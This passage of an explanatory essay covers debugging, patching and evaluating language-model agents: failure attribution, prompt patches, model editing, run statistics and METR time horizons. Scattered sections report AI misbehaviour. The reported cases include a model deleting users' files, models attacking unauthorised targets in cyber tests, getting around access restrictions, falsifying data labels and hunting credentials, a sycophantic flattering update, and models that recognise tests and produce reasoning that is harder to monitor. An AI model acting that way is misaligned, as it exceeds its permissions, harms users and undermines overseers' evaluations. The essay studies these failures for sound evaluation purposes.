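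A developer can still look for a cause elsewhere, such as a bug in the harness, a misleading document in the prompt, or an early step that sent the rest of the run in the wrong direction. Often she can only identify the conditions in which a failure is likely. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said this most commonly happened when Codex had full access to a computer without the usual protections. The model would try to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting that gives the location of the user's personal folder, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake. Users who know this can protect themselves, but it doesn't explain why the model makes the mistake on some runs and not others.

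### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An agent can make a mistake and carry on without warning, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, whereas a conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. The agent's developer may therefore have to search a long trajectory for the origin of a wrong result. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding that origin.

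Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow from the correction. If several errors meet this test, the earliest one counts. Suppose the refund agent reads the policy correctly at step 3, wrongly writes at step 5 that the purchase falls within the refund window, and pays at step 6. Correcting either step 5 or step 6 would have prevented the loss, so step 5 is the decisive error.

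The Who&When dataset contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels. GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases when it read a whole log at once, and found the exact step responsible in 14.2 percent when it read one step at a time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method found the exact step close to zero percent of the time.

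Newer models do better on these logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step where the error began in 30 to 36 percent of the Who&When logs, but in only 3 to 13 percent of the paper's own collection of 1,140 failures, whose logs average 156 steps. A new method, which first collects suspicious steps and then checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction, raised this to 24 percent. In a typical log, 48 more steps followed the original error. In one case, an agent planning a trip treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different part of the budget but left the room price wrong.

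More complete logs make the decisive step easier to find. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with full inputs and a working copy of each system. A model found the decisive step in 30 percent of cases with the full logs, compared with 17 percent with only the outputs. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the figure to 33 percent.

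*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 91 percent, but only on short logs into which researchers had inserted an error. Its method learns from labelled failures which words and character patterns distinguish the faulty step from others in the same log. On the natural failures collected by Chen and colleagues, it found the faulty step in only 27 percent of cases. With the content words hidden, it still found 87 percent of the inserted errors, although it could hardly have judged whether a step made sense. The method may partly recognise how an inserted error is written, so its high score is probably weak evidence of how well it finds real failures.

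Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues had two people label the same log, they chose the same step in 40 percent of comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38 percent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was right to start by writing code. The paper argues that models appear bad at failure attribution mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. When the researchers asked models several times and compared the results with all the experts' views, the models did well.

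This criticism of the scores is fair. If two people agree only 40 percent of the time, a model that finds 24 percent of the agreed steps is closer to human performance than it seems. But the criticism also suggests that debugging is difficult, because a failure that several different changes would have prevented may have no single cause.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the more basic objection that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell whether a suspicious step caused the failure or merely came before it. One earlier study found that agents often fail to check their work even in successful runs, so a missing check in a failed run may not be the cause. To test a suspicious step, the developer has to restore the state just before it, change only that step, and let the agent continue. She might run the refund agent 100 times with its mistaken sentence about the refund window and 100 times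 with a corrected one. If it pays in 90 of the first runs and 2 of the second, she has good evidence that the sentence affects the outcome.

Such experiments can reveal causes that a reader would probably miss. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Chen, Su and colleagues gave models the same wrong claim, labelled either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from elsewhere. But this kind of test relies on restoring the run accurately, so a developer who cannot reproduce a failure will also struggle to prove what caused it. In the methods they reviewed, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how closely the restored runs match the originals.

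*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping people involved in failure attribution for now. The guide also cites a method in which developers read at least 100 trajectories, note the first error in each, sort the errors into five to ten groups, and start with the most common group. Automatic methods may help with this even if they are unreliable on individual cases. In the Who&When tests on one system, all three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures.

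### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study what the calculations inside a network represent, can sometimes trace a particular kind of mistake to a mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents facts about people. They found internal signals that make the model decline to answer by default, and others that switch off this refusal when the model recognises a name. If the model recognises a name but knows little about the person, the refusal can still switch off, and the model makes something up. When the researchers activated the signals for a familiar name, the model invented facts about a person it did not know. This is much stronger evidence of the cause than a log provides, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and the behaviour changed with it.

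The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and those prompts were far shorter than an agent's trajectory. It also explains a tendency of the model without identifying which weight to change. A less ambitious approach uses signals inside one model to search the logs of another. Duan and colleagues describe MASPrism, a 2026 method in which a small model processes a failed trajectory. MASPrism ranks the steps most likely to contain the error using the small model's token probabilities and its attention weights, which indicate how strongly it connects different parts of the text. This may point a developer to the right step, but it doesn't reveal the calculations in the model that failed.

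### Intermittent faults in ordinary software

The debugging cycle may oversimplify conventional software, where programmers have long dealt with failures that come and go. In a race condition, for example, two parts of a program use the same data at once, and the result depends on which is faster. Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied failures of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers. He suspected that most faults in well-tested software are temporary, because testing has already removed the ones that happen every time. If so, restarting the program and trying again will usually work, because conditions will have changed slightly. He called the temporary faults Heisenbugs and the repeatable ones Bohrbugs. Uppal (2011) describes a Heisenbug as one that disappears or changes when a programmer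 tries to debug it, as Anthropic's token-selection bug did.

Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs, yet these caused few system failures. Tandem didn't need to find every bug because it divided its software into parts that checked their own data and stopped as soon as they found an error, so that a second copy could take over and retry. Tandem's experience is a strong objection to the idea that language models are uniquely hard to debug, and many of the same techniques work for them.

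| Technique | Ordinary software | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record selected events and values | Can record the full text the model receives and returns, but not why it chose its words |
| Replay | Repeats the original execution | Works for the harness and stored tool results; repeating the model's own calculations requires control of the server |
| Retrying | Often works, because the fault was temporary | Helps with errors that vary, if something detects them |
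| Statistics | Link failures to versions, machines or settings | Work in the same way, and also measure how often the model itself fails |
| Stepping through code | Leads to the faulty instruction | Works for the harness, but inside the model it shows only arithmetic |

Statistical methods carry over best to language models. OpenAI's engineers found the weaker machines by testing each type of hardware separately, much as they would have for any other program. Retrying carries over less well because Gray's method relies on software that stops when it detects a fault. The refund agent detects no fault when it writes "within", and the shop has already paid by the time someone notices the mistake.

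The larger difference is in what engineers can do once they have found the fault. A race condition may crash a program only once a month, but the instruction that would prevent it is always missing from the code. A programmer who discovers this can explain every crash it caused and add the instruction. The developer of the refund agent may work out that the bad runs begin with the word "within" and measure how often the model chooses it. She wants to lower that probability, but there is no instruction in the code that she can add or correct to do so.

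## Whether a fix can be confined and confirmed

The developer of the refund agent has no faulty line to correct, but she can try to make "within" less likely. She can add an instruction to the prompt, edit the weights that hold a particular fact, or train the model further. The debugging cycle assumes that such a change will affect only the failure she wants to remove, and that a passing test will show it worked.

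### Adding an instruction

The easiest patch is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as telling the agent to count the days since the purchase before it issues a refund. But the prompt then includes that instruction on every request, and the probability of every later token depends on it, even when a customer only wants to change an address.

Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it. The instruction was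 only about length, but Anthropic had already noticed that writing more made the model better at hard problems. The line also reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem.

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Rong He measured how much such a patch affects other answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions under a short set of instructions and got 143 right. The model then saw one of its failures with the correct answer and rewrote the instructions. Over 27 rewrites, the new instructions fixed the question it had seen 52 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for its other failures. But the average rewrite fixed about 10 of the 37 failures and broke about 44 of the 143 correct answers, so accuracy fell by 19 percentage points.

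More than half of the broken answers had the wrong format. The original instructions told the model to keep its reasoning short and finish with a line beginning "Answer:", and most rewrites changed that part. With looser marking and a higher length limit, accuracy fell by about 10 points. In a second experiment, the harness controlled the answer format so that rewrites could not change it, and accuracy on new questions fell by no more than 1 point. Developers can therefore avoid much of the damage, but the rewrites in the second experiment did not improve the model.

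Rewrites did help when many failures had the same cause. In one test, the agent used helper code with planted bugs to answer questions about a simulated shop. One function, for example, read only the first page of a customer's orders. Editing the faulty function fixed 90 percent of the new failures caused by its bug and broke about 5 percent of the correct answers. This is close to ordinary debugging, except that the model was told which function to edit.

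Finding the cause was harder when the model had to do it alone. Another planted rule made the agent write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the marking required "5". The model was shown a failure of this kind in 12 cases and never neutralised the rule. In six of them it claimed that the agent had disobeyed the rule, and two of the 12 rewrites stated the rule more firmly.

Stronger models seem to respond better to added instructions. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), a sentence telling models to preserve existing code reduced unnecessary changes in most leading models, and their repairs were at least as accurate as before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra attempted difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions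 did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

An instruction written for one model may also have less effect on another. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In workplace tasks designed to cause trouble, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. It cut Astra's rate, which was already much lower, from 6.8 to 4.3 percent.

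### Editing a stored fact

Some failures come from a wrong fact that the model learned in training. Researchers have tried to change single facts directly in the weights, most famously with ROME (2022) and its successor MEMIT (2023), which can change many facts at once. Both treat part of the network as a store in which a subject's name retrieves facts about it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give the general calculation behind such methods, which look for the change Δ that minimises

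Σ_edit ‖(W + Δ)k_i − m_i‖ + λ Σ_keep ‖(W + Δ)k_j − m_j‖

W is a table of weights in one layer. For each fact to edit, k_i is the list of numbers that represents the subject's name as input to that layer, and m_i is the output that would make the model give the new answer. The second sum covers unrelated text whose outputs should stay the same, and λ sets how much weight the second sum gets.

The calculation behind an edit favours a strong link between a name and a new answer, and the model may learn nothing more than that link. Liu and colleagues describe an edit that changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and gave the same answer when the sentence ended in "is not". All nine methods they tested failed on negated sentences in all four datasets. Language models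 often handle negation badly, so the edits may not have caused all of these failures. But the methods also did much worse when the model had to say whether the new fact was true or false, a test that involves no negation.

A successful edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If a model learns that a country has a new president, it should name a different person as the president's spouse. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic test of these ripple effects, in 2024. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of up to 24 percent between scores on edited facts and on facts that should follow from them. This is weak evidence about current models, because the tests used versions of GPT-2, which is years out of date and did badly even on the edited facts. Some of the rules used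 to derive the other facts are also doubtful. One assumes that married people share a citizenship, so a model would be marked wrong for changing a woman's citizenship but not her husband's.

Early tests made model editing look much better than it was. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had answered incorrectly. The methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent in earlier work. The earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words as it produced each word of its answer, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. "April 1st" therefore counted as correct even if the model would have gone on to write "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

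Damage also built up from one edit to the next. After 1,000 edits, made one at a time, models edited with the six methods answered an average of 9 percent of the edited questions correctly. A simple form of further training reached 40 percent, while the other five methods averaged about 3 percent. The average score across all six methods was 21 percent on a test of whether the models retained unrelated knowledge. One method, GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, scored 100 percent on that test but about 2 percent on the edited questions. Code models had similar trouble in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025). After successive edits, pass@5 on tasks related to the edits fell from 1.00 to almost zero for most methods, and most methods also lowered performance on unrelated tasks.

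Newer editing methods cause much less damage. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that older editors lost nearly all general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method kept most of it through 20,877 edits. AlphaEdit was one of the editors that collapsed, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found only a gradual decline over 10,000 edits, and the decline varied between models. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes another method that preserved general language understanding after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. These results are good evidence that an edit no longer has to harm unrelated abilities, but general language tests do not measure whether the model has learned what follows from the new fact.

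None of these methods would help the refund agent much. It read the correct 30-day limit in the policy and then reasoned badly about it, so there is no wrong fact to replace.

### Further training

Further training can change a model's general behaviour, so it is more powerful than an edit but harder to confine. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

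The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI also wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects. It did not publish an experiment that separated the changes, so how much each contributed remains uncertain.

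OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such tests partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had rewarded, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too agreeable. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive.

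By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Rolling back is the most dependable way to undo a bad update because it restores weights whose behaviour people already know, but it also discards the update's improvements. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. The incident shows that tests can miss a side effect nobody thought to measure. But the update was a broad set of improvements rather than a fix for one failure, so it is weak evidence of how far the effects of a small, careful round of training would spread.

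### What one successful rerun shows

Suppose the agent wrongly pays one in six requests on 33-day-old orders. The developer adds her instruction and reruns the sixth request, and the agent escalates it. It would have done so five times out of six without the instruction. If she initially thought the instruction was equally likely to work completely or do nothing, this result should raise her confidence that it works from 50 to about 55 percent.

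To test the patch, she needs 17 clean runs, the same number of runs she needed to reproduce the failure, because a patch that does nothing has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 17. If the agent originally failed one time in 20, she needs 59. Even those 59 clean runs show only that the failure rate has fallen, since by the rule of three they are still consistent with a rate of about 5 percent.

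A single rerun is informative only if the failure happened every time before the fix. On ShellBench, about 23 percent of GPT-6 Astra's failures would disappear on a second attempt. If a developer responded to each failure by adding a meaningless sentence to the prompt and rerunning the task once, nearly a quarter of the failures would seem to be fixed.

Trying several patches raises the chance that a useless one will appear to work. If she tests ten useless instructions with 17 reruns each, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one passes every rerun. So when an instruction passes, she should test it again on new runs before she trusts it.

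### How many runs a comparison needs

Often a patch reduces a failure without ending it, and the developer has to compare two rates. Let p₁ be the failure rate before the patch and p₂ the rate after it. The number of runs she needs on each side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a drop from 5 to 2 percent, the sum in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0196 = 0.0671. Dividing by 0.03² gives 74.6, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 585 runs before the patch and as many after it.

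| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 5% | 2% | 585 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

The 1,170 runs needed to confirm a drop from 5 to 2 percent would cost about $1,300 at ShellBench's estimate of $1.10 per attempt. A company can afford that for an important failure but probably not for every complaint. Fixes for rare failures are the most expensive to confirm, although those failures may matter most.

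Checking for regressions can take even more runs. If an agent passes 80 percent of its other tasks, detecting a fall to 77 percent takes about 2,900 runs before the fix and another 2,900 after it. Using the same tasks both times reduces the number, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Anthropic's length limit passed weeks of testing partly because its effect was small and appeared in only one of the broader evaluations.

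The two sets of runs also have to differ only in the patch. *When Models Edit Too Much* compared prompts with and without an instruction to preserve code. In one model's run without the instruction, an overloaded test system killed 112 of the 400 tests, while the matching run with the instruction was unaffected. If left unrepaired, this would have made the instruction seem far more helpful than it was.

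Even trivial changes to a prompt can move a score. When Rong He altered only the spacing in a set of instructions, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, another small model, changed by −1.7 to +4.2 points. If a patch raises accuracy by 2 points, the developer cannot yet tell whether the new words helped or any change to the text would have done the same. Testing a few neutral rewordings alongside the patch would help her judge.

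### Similar requests that still fail

A patch can fix the reported case and still fail for another customer. The developer could tell the agent that an order bought 33 days ago is too old for a refund, rerun the sixth request hundreds of times, and see no more wrong payments. She still wouldn't know whether the agent would correctly handle a 34-day-old order, or a customer who gives the date of purchase and leaves the agent to count the days.

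In ordinary code, one comparison with the number 30 decides all these cases, so a test on either side of the limit covers the rest reasonably well. With a language model, there is no such guarantee. In Rong He's first experiment, the rewrites fixed other failures of the same type only 3.6 points more often than failures of different types, a difference that could easily be chance. One rewrite copied the answer to the failed question, 11, into the instructions.

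The developer therefore needs test cases that she didn't use when writing the patch. For the refund agent, she could vary the age of the order, the refund limit and the customer's wording, and include orders that the agent should refund. Without those refundable orders, an instruction that made the agent refuse every refund would pass the tests.

### When a whole class of failures becomes rarer

Training has made some classes of failure much rarer, which is the best evidence against pessimism about fixing models. OpenAI built one test after earlier models misbehaved while working on problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In these problems, a model has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. For the test, OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and put a second flag in a nearby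 system that the model had no permission to attack.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 55 percent in the system card and 60 percent in a slightly updated version of the test, while Astra's is zero in both. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks and did not build training exercises to match the test, so the result suggests that the model applied what it had learned to a new situation.

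The launch post does not give the number of cases, but the system card implies a minimum. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3 percent of cases in the updated test, and even a single success would round to more than 0.3 percent if there were fewer than 286 cases. If Astra was tested on 286 cases, zero attacks put the 95 percent upper limit on its attack rate at about 1 percent. Ten cases would have been enough to show that Astra attacked less often than its predecessor, since a model that attacks 48 percent of the time has only about a 0.1 percent chance of making no attacks in ten cases.

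The limit of 1 percent applies only to cases like those in the test, and it is too low if many of those cases were repeated attempts at the same few problems. OpenAI notes that the test had just two planted systems and says that zero attacks "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary. For example, the UK AI Security Institute also gave Astra a hard cybersecurity problem and a way to go outside it, and Astra attacked in 12 percent of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet.

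Other failure rates in the system card also fell sharply, but not to zero. Astra tried to get around warnings and access restrictions in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, so even this large sample contained few serious failures.

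A new model can behave worse than its predecessor in some ways. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Astra's training also had effects its developers did not want. Its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and in the coding tasks the monitor flagged it more often for searching for passwords and other credentials, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became less common.

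Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models attacked less in a replayed cybersecurity test and more often wrote that they were being tested. Similarly, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion does not explain the improvement.

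On the ExploitGym problems, the older model reasoned about how the trap had been built and still attacked in about half the cases. This makes it less likely that Astra held back only because it saw the trap. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected a test and testing time was short.

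### Removing a fault and lowering a rate

Programmers usually say they have fixed something when they have removed a fault. Anthropic did this when it corrected the bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, and engineers could explain why that failure would not return unless someone changed the code again. When OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope, it made a failure less frequent, but nobody can point to the part of the model that used to cause the attacks. The evidence for the improvement is a count of failures on a particular set of tests.

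A system can improve even when most of its patches don't fix the failures that prompted them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an AI agent that repeatedly changes its own code after a failed task and builds on the versions that score best. Rong He examined 145 of these changes from several versions of the system and found that 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them. About 16 would be expected to do so if the choice of failure had made no difference. In the main run on software repair, a typical change fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, yet the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent. A simulation in which changes did as much harm as good on average reached almost the same score just by building on the better ones.

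If the shop receives 10,000 requests a year for refunds on purchases that are too old, lowering the agent's failure rate from 5 to 2 percent cuts the expected number of wrong payments from 500 to 200. If the developer instead adds a date check to the refund tool, and the tool has the right purchase dates and limit, it will reject all 10,000 requests, even if the model still writes "within" as often as before.

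## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a task

An agent needs only a few steps to process a refund, but a coding task can take hundreds, and a mistake at any step may spoil the result. Long tasks therefore fail more often than short ones. How much more often depends on how mistakes at different steps are related and whether the agent can repair them.

### Independent steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then

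success = p^t

To find the length at which success falls to a level s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table shows how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to each level.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
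| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

If p is the chance that an agent gets a step right, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p) when errors are rare, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The difference between 99 and 99.9 percent accuracy is hard to notice in single steps, but over 200 steps it raises the chance of making no mistakes from 13 to 82 percent.

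### LeCun's argument from compounding error

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this formula to language models. If each token has a chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign of models that write one token after another.

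The mathematics is right if errors are independent, every token is equally likely to be wrong, and the model cannot correct itself, but none of these assumptions holds exactly.

Errors tend to cluster within runs. A model that misreads a refund policy may write several false statements in that run and none in others. For a given average accuracy, clustering makes a run without errors more likely. If each of two steps is right 90 percent of the time, both are right in 81 percent of runs when errors are independent, but in 90 percent when errors always occur together.

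Tokens also differ greatly in risk. Most can vary harmlessly. For example, a change in server load can alter the wording of an answer but not its result. A wordy answer is therefore not necessarily riskier than a short one. Accuracy can also fall during a long run, in which case LeCun's formula would underestimate the chance of failure.

An agent cannot take back a token, but it can write a correction, and outside feedback, such as a failed test, often shows it that something is wrong. If it repairs a share r of its errors in time, unrepaired errors occur at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − r) per step. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps and repairs nine errors in ten can go 693 steps before its chance of success falls to half, the same as an agent with 99.9 percent accuracy that repairs nothing. Its chance of success still falls exponentially, but much more slowly than without repair. Repair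 does not help with actions the agent cannot undo, such as sending a customer money.

LeCun could reply that e counts only errors that put a correct answer permanently out of reach. But e is then much smaller than the rate at which models write something false, and the formula allows it to shrink further. An agent that succeeds on half of its 100,000-token runs has an e of about seven in a million. The argument explains why a given model does worse on longer tasks, but it doesn't limit how long a task future models can complete.

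### METR's time horizon

Much of the evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR runs each model several times on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits the curve

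success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work.

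The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
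| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the January analysis, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high.

By then the strongest models were passing most of the tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". In November it published a new round of tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and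 more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

The older suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It also shows that the results are sensitive to a few tasks, since leaving out the tasks that anyone can find online cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven.

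The choice of curve can also cause better results on short tasks to lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real ones make it slope more gently and reach the 50 percent level later.

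The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those human times could still make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

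The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that it is roughly constant for each agent, so that success falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the p^t model with task length measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

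Under this model, the 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, or about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. His curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

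In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula matches Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as in a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, it falls, so something that has survived for a while becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and a k of about 0.37 for people. At a k of 0.6, the hazard drops by 24 percent each time the length doubles.

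On 4 February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his hypothesis and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He puts the typical value of k for models at about 0.6, the lower end of Hamilton's range.

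Later measurements are also evidence against a constant hazard. If the hazard were constant, Opus 4.6, which has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, would have an 80 percent horizon of nearly four hours. METR estimates about 70 minutes from its curve, and no more than about twice that from the alternative curves it tried.

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours.

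| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
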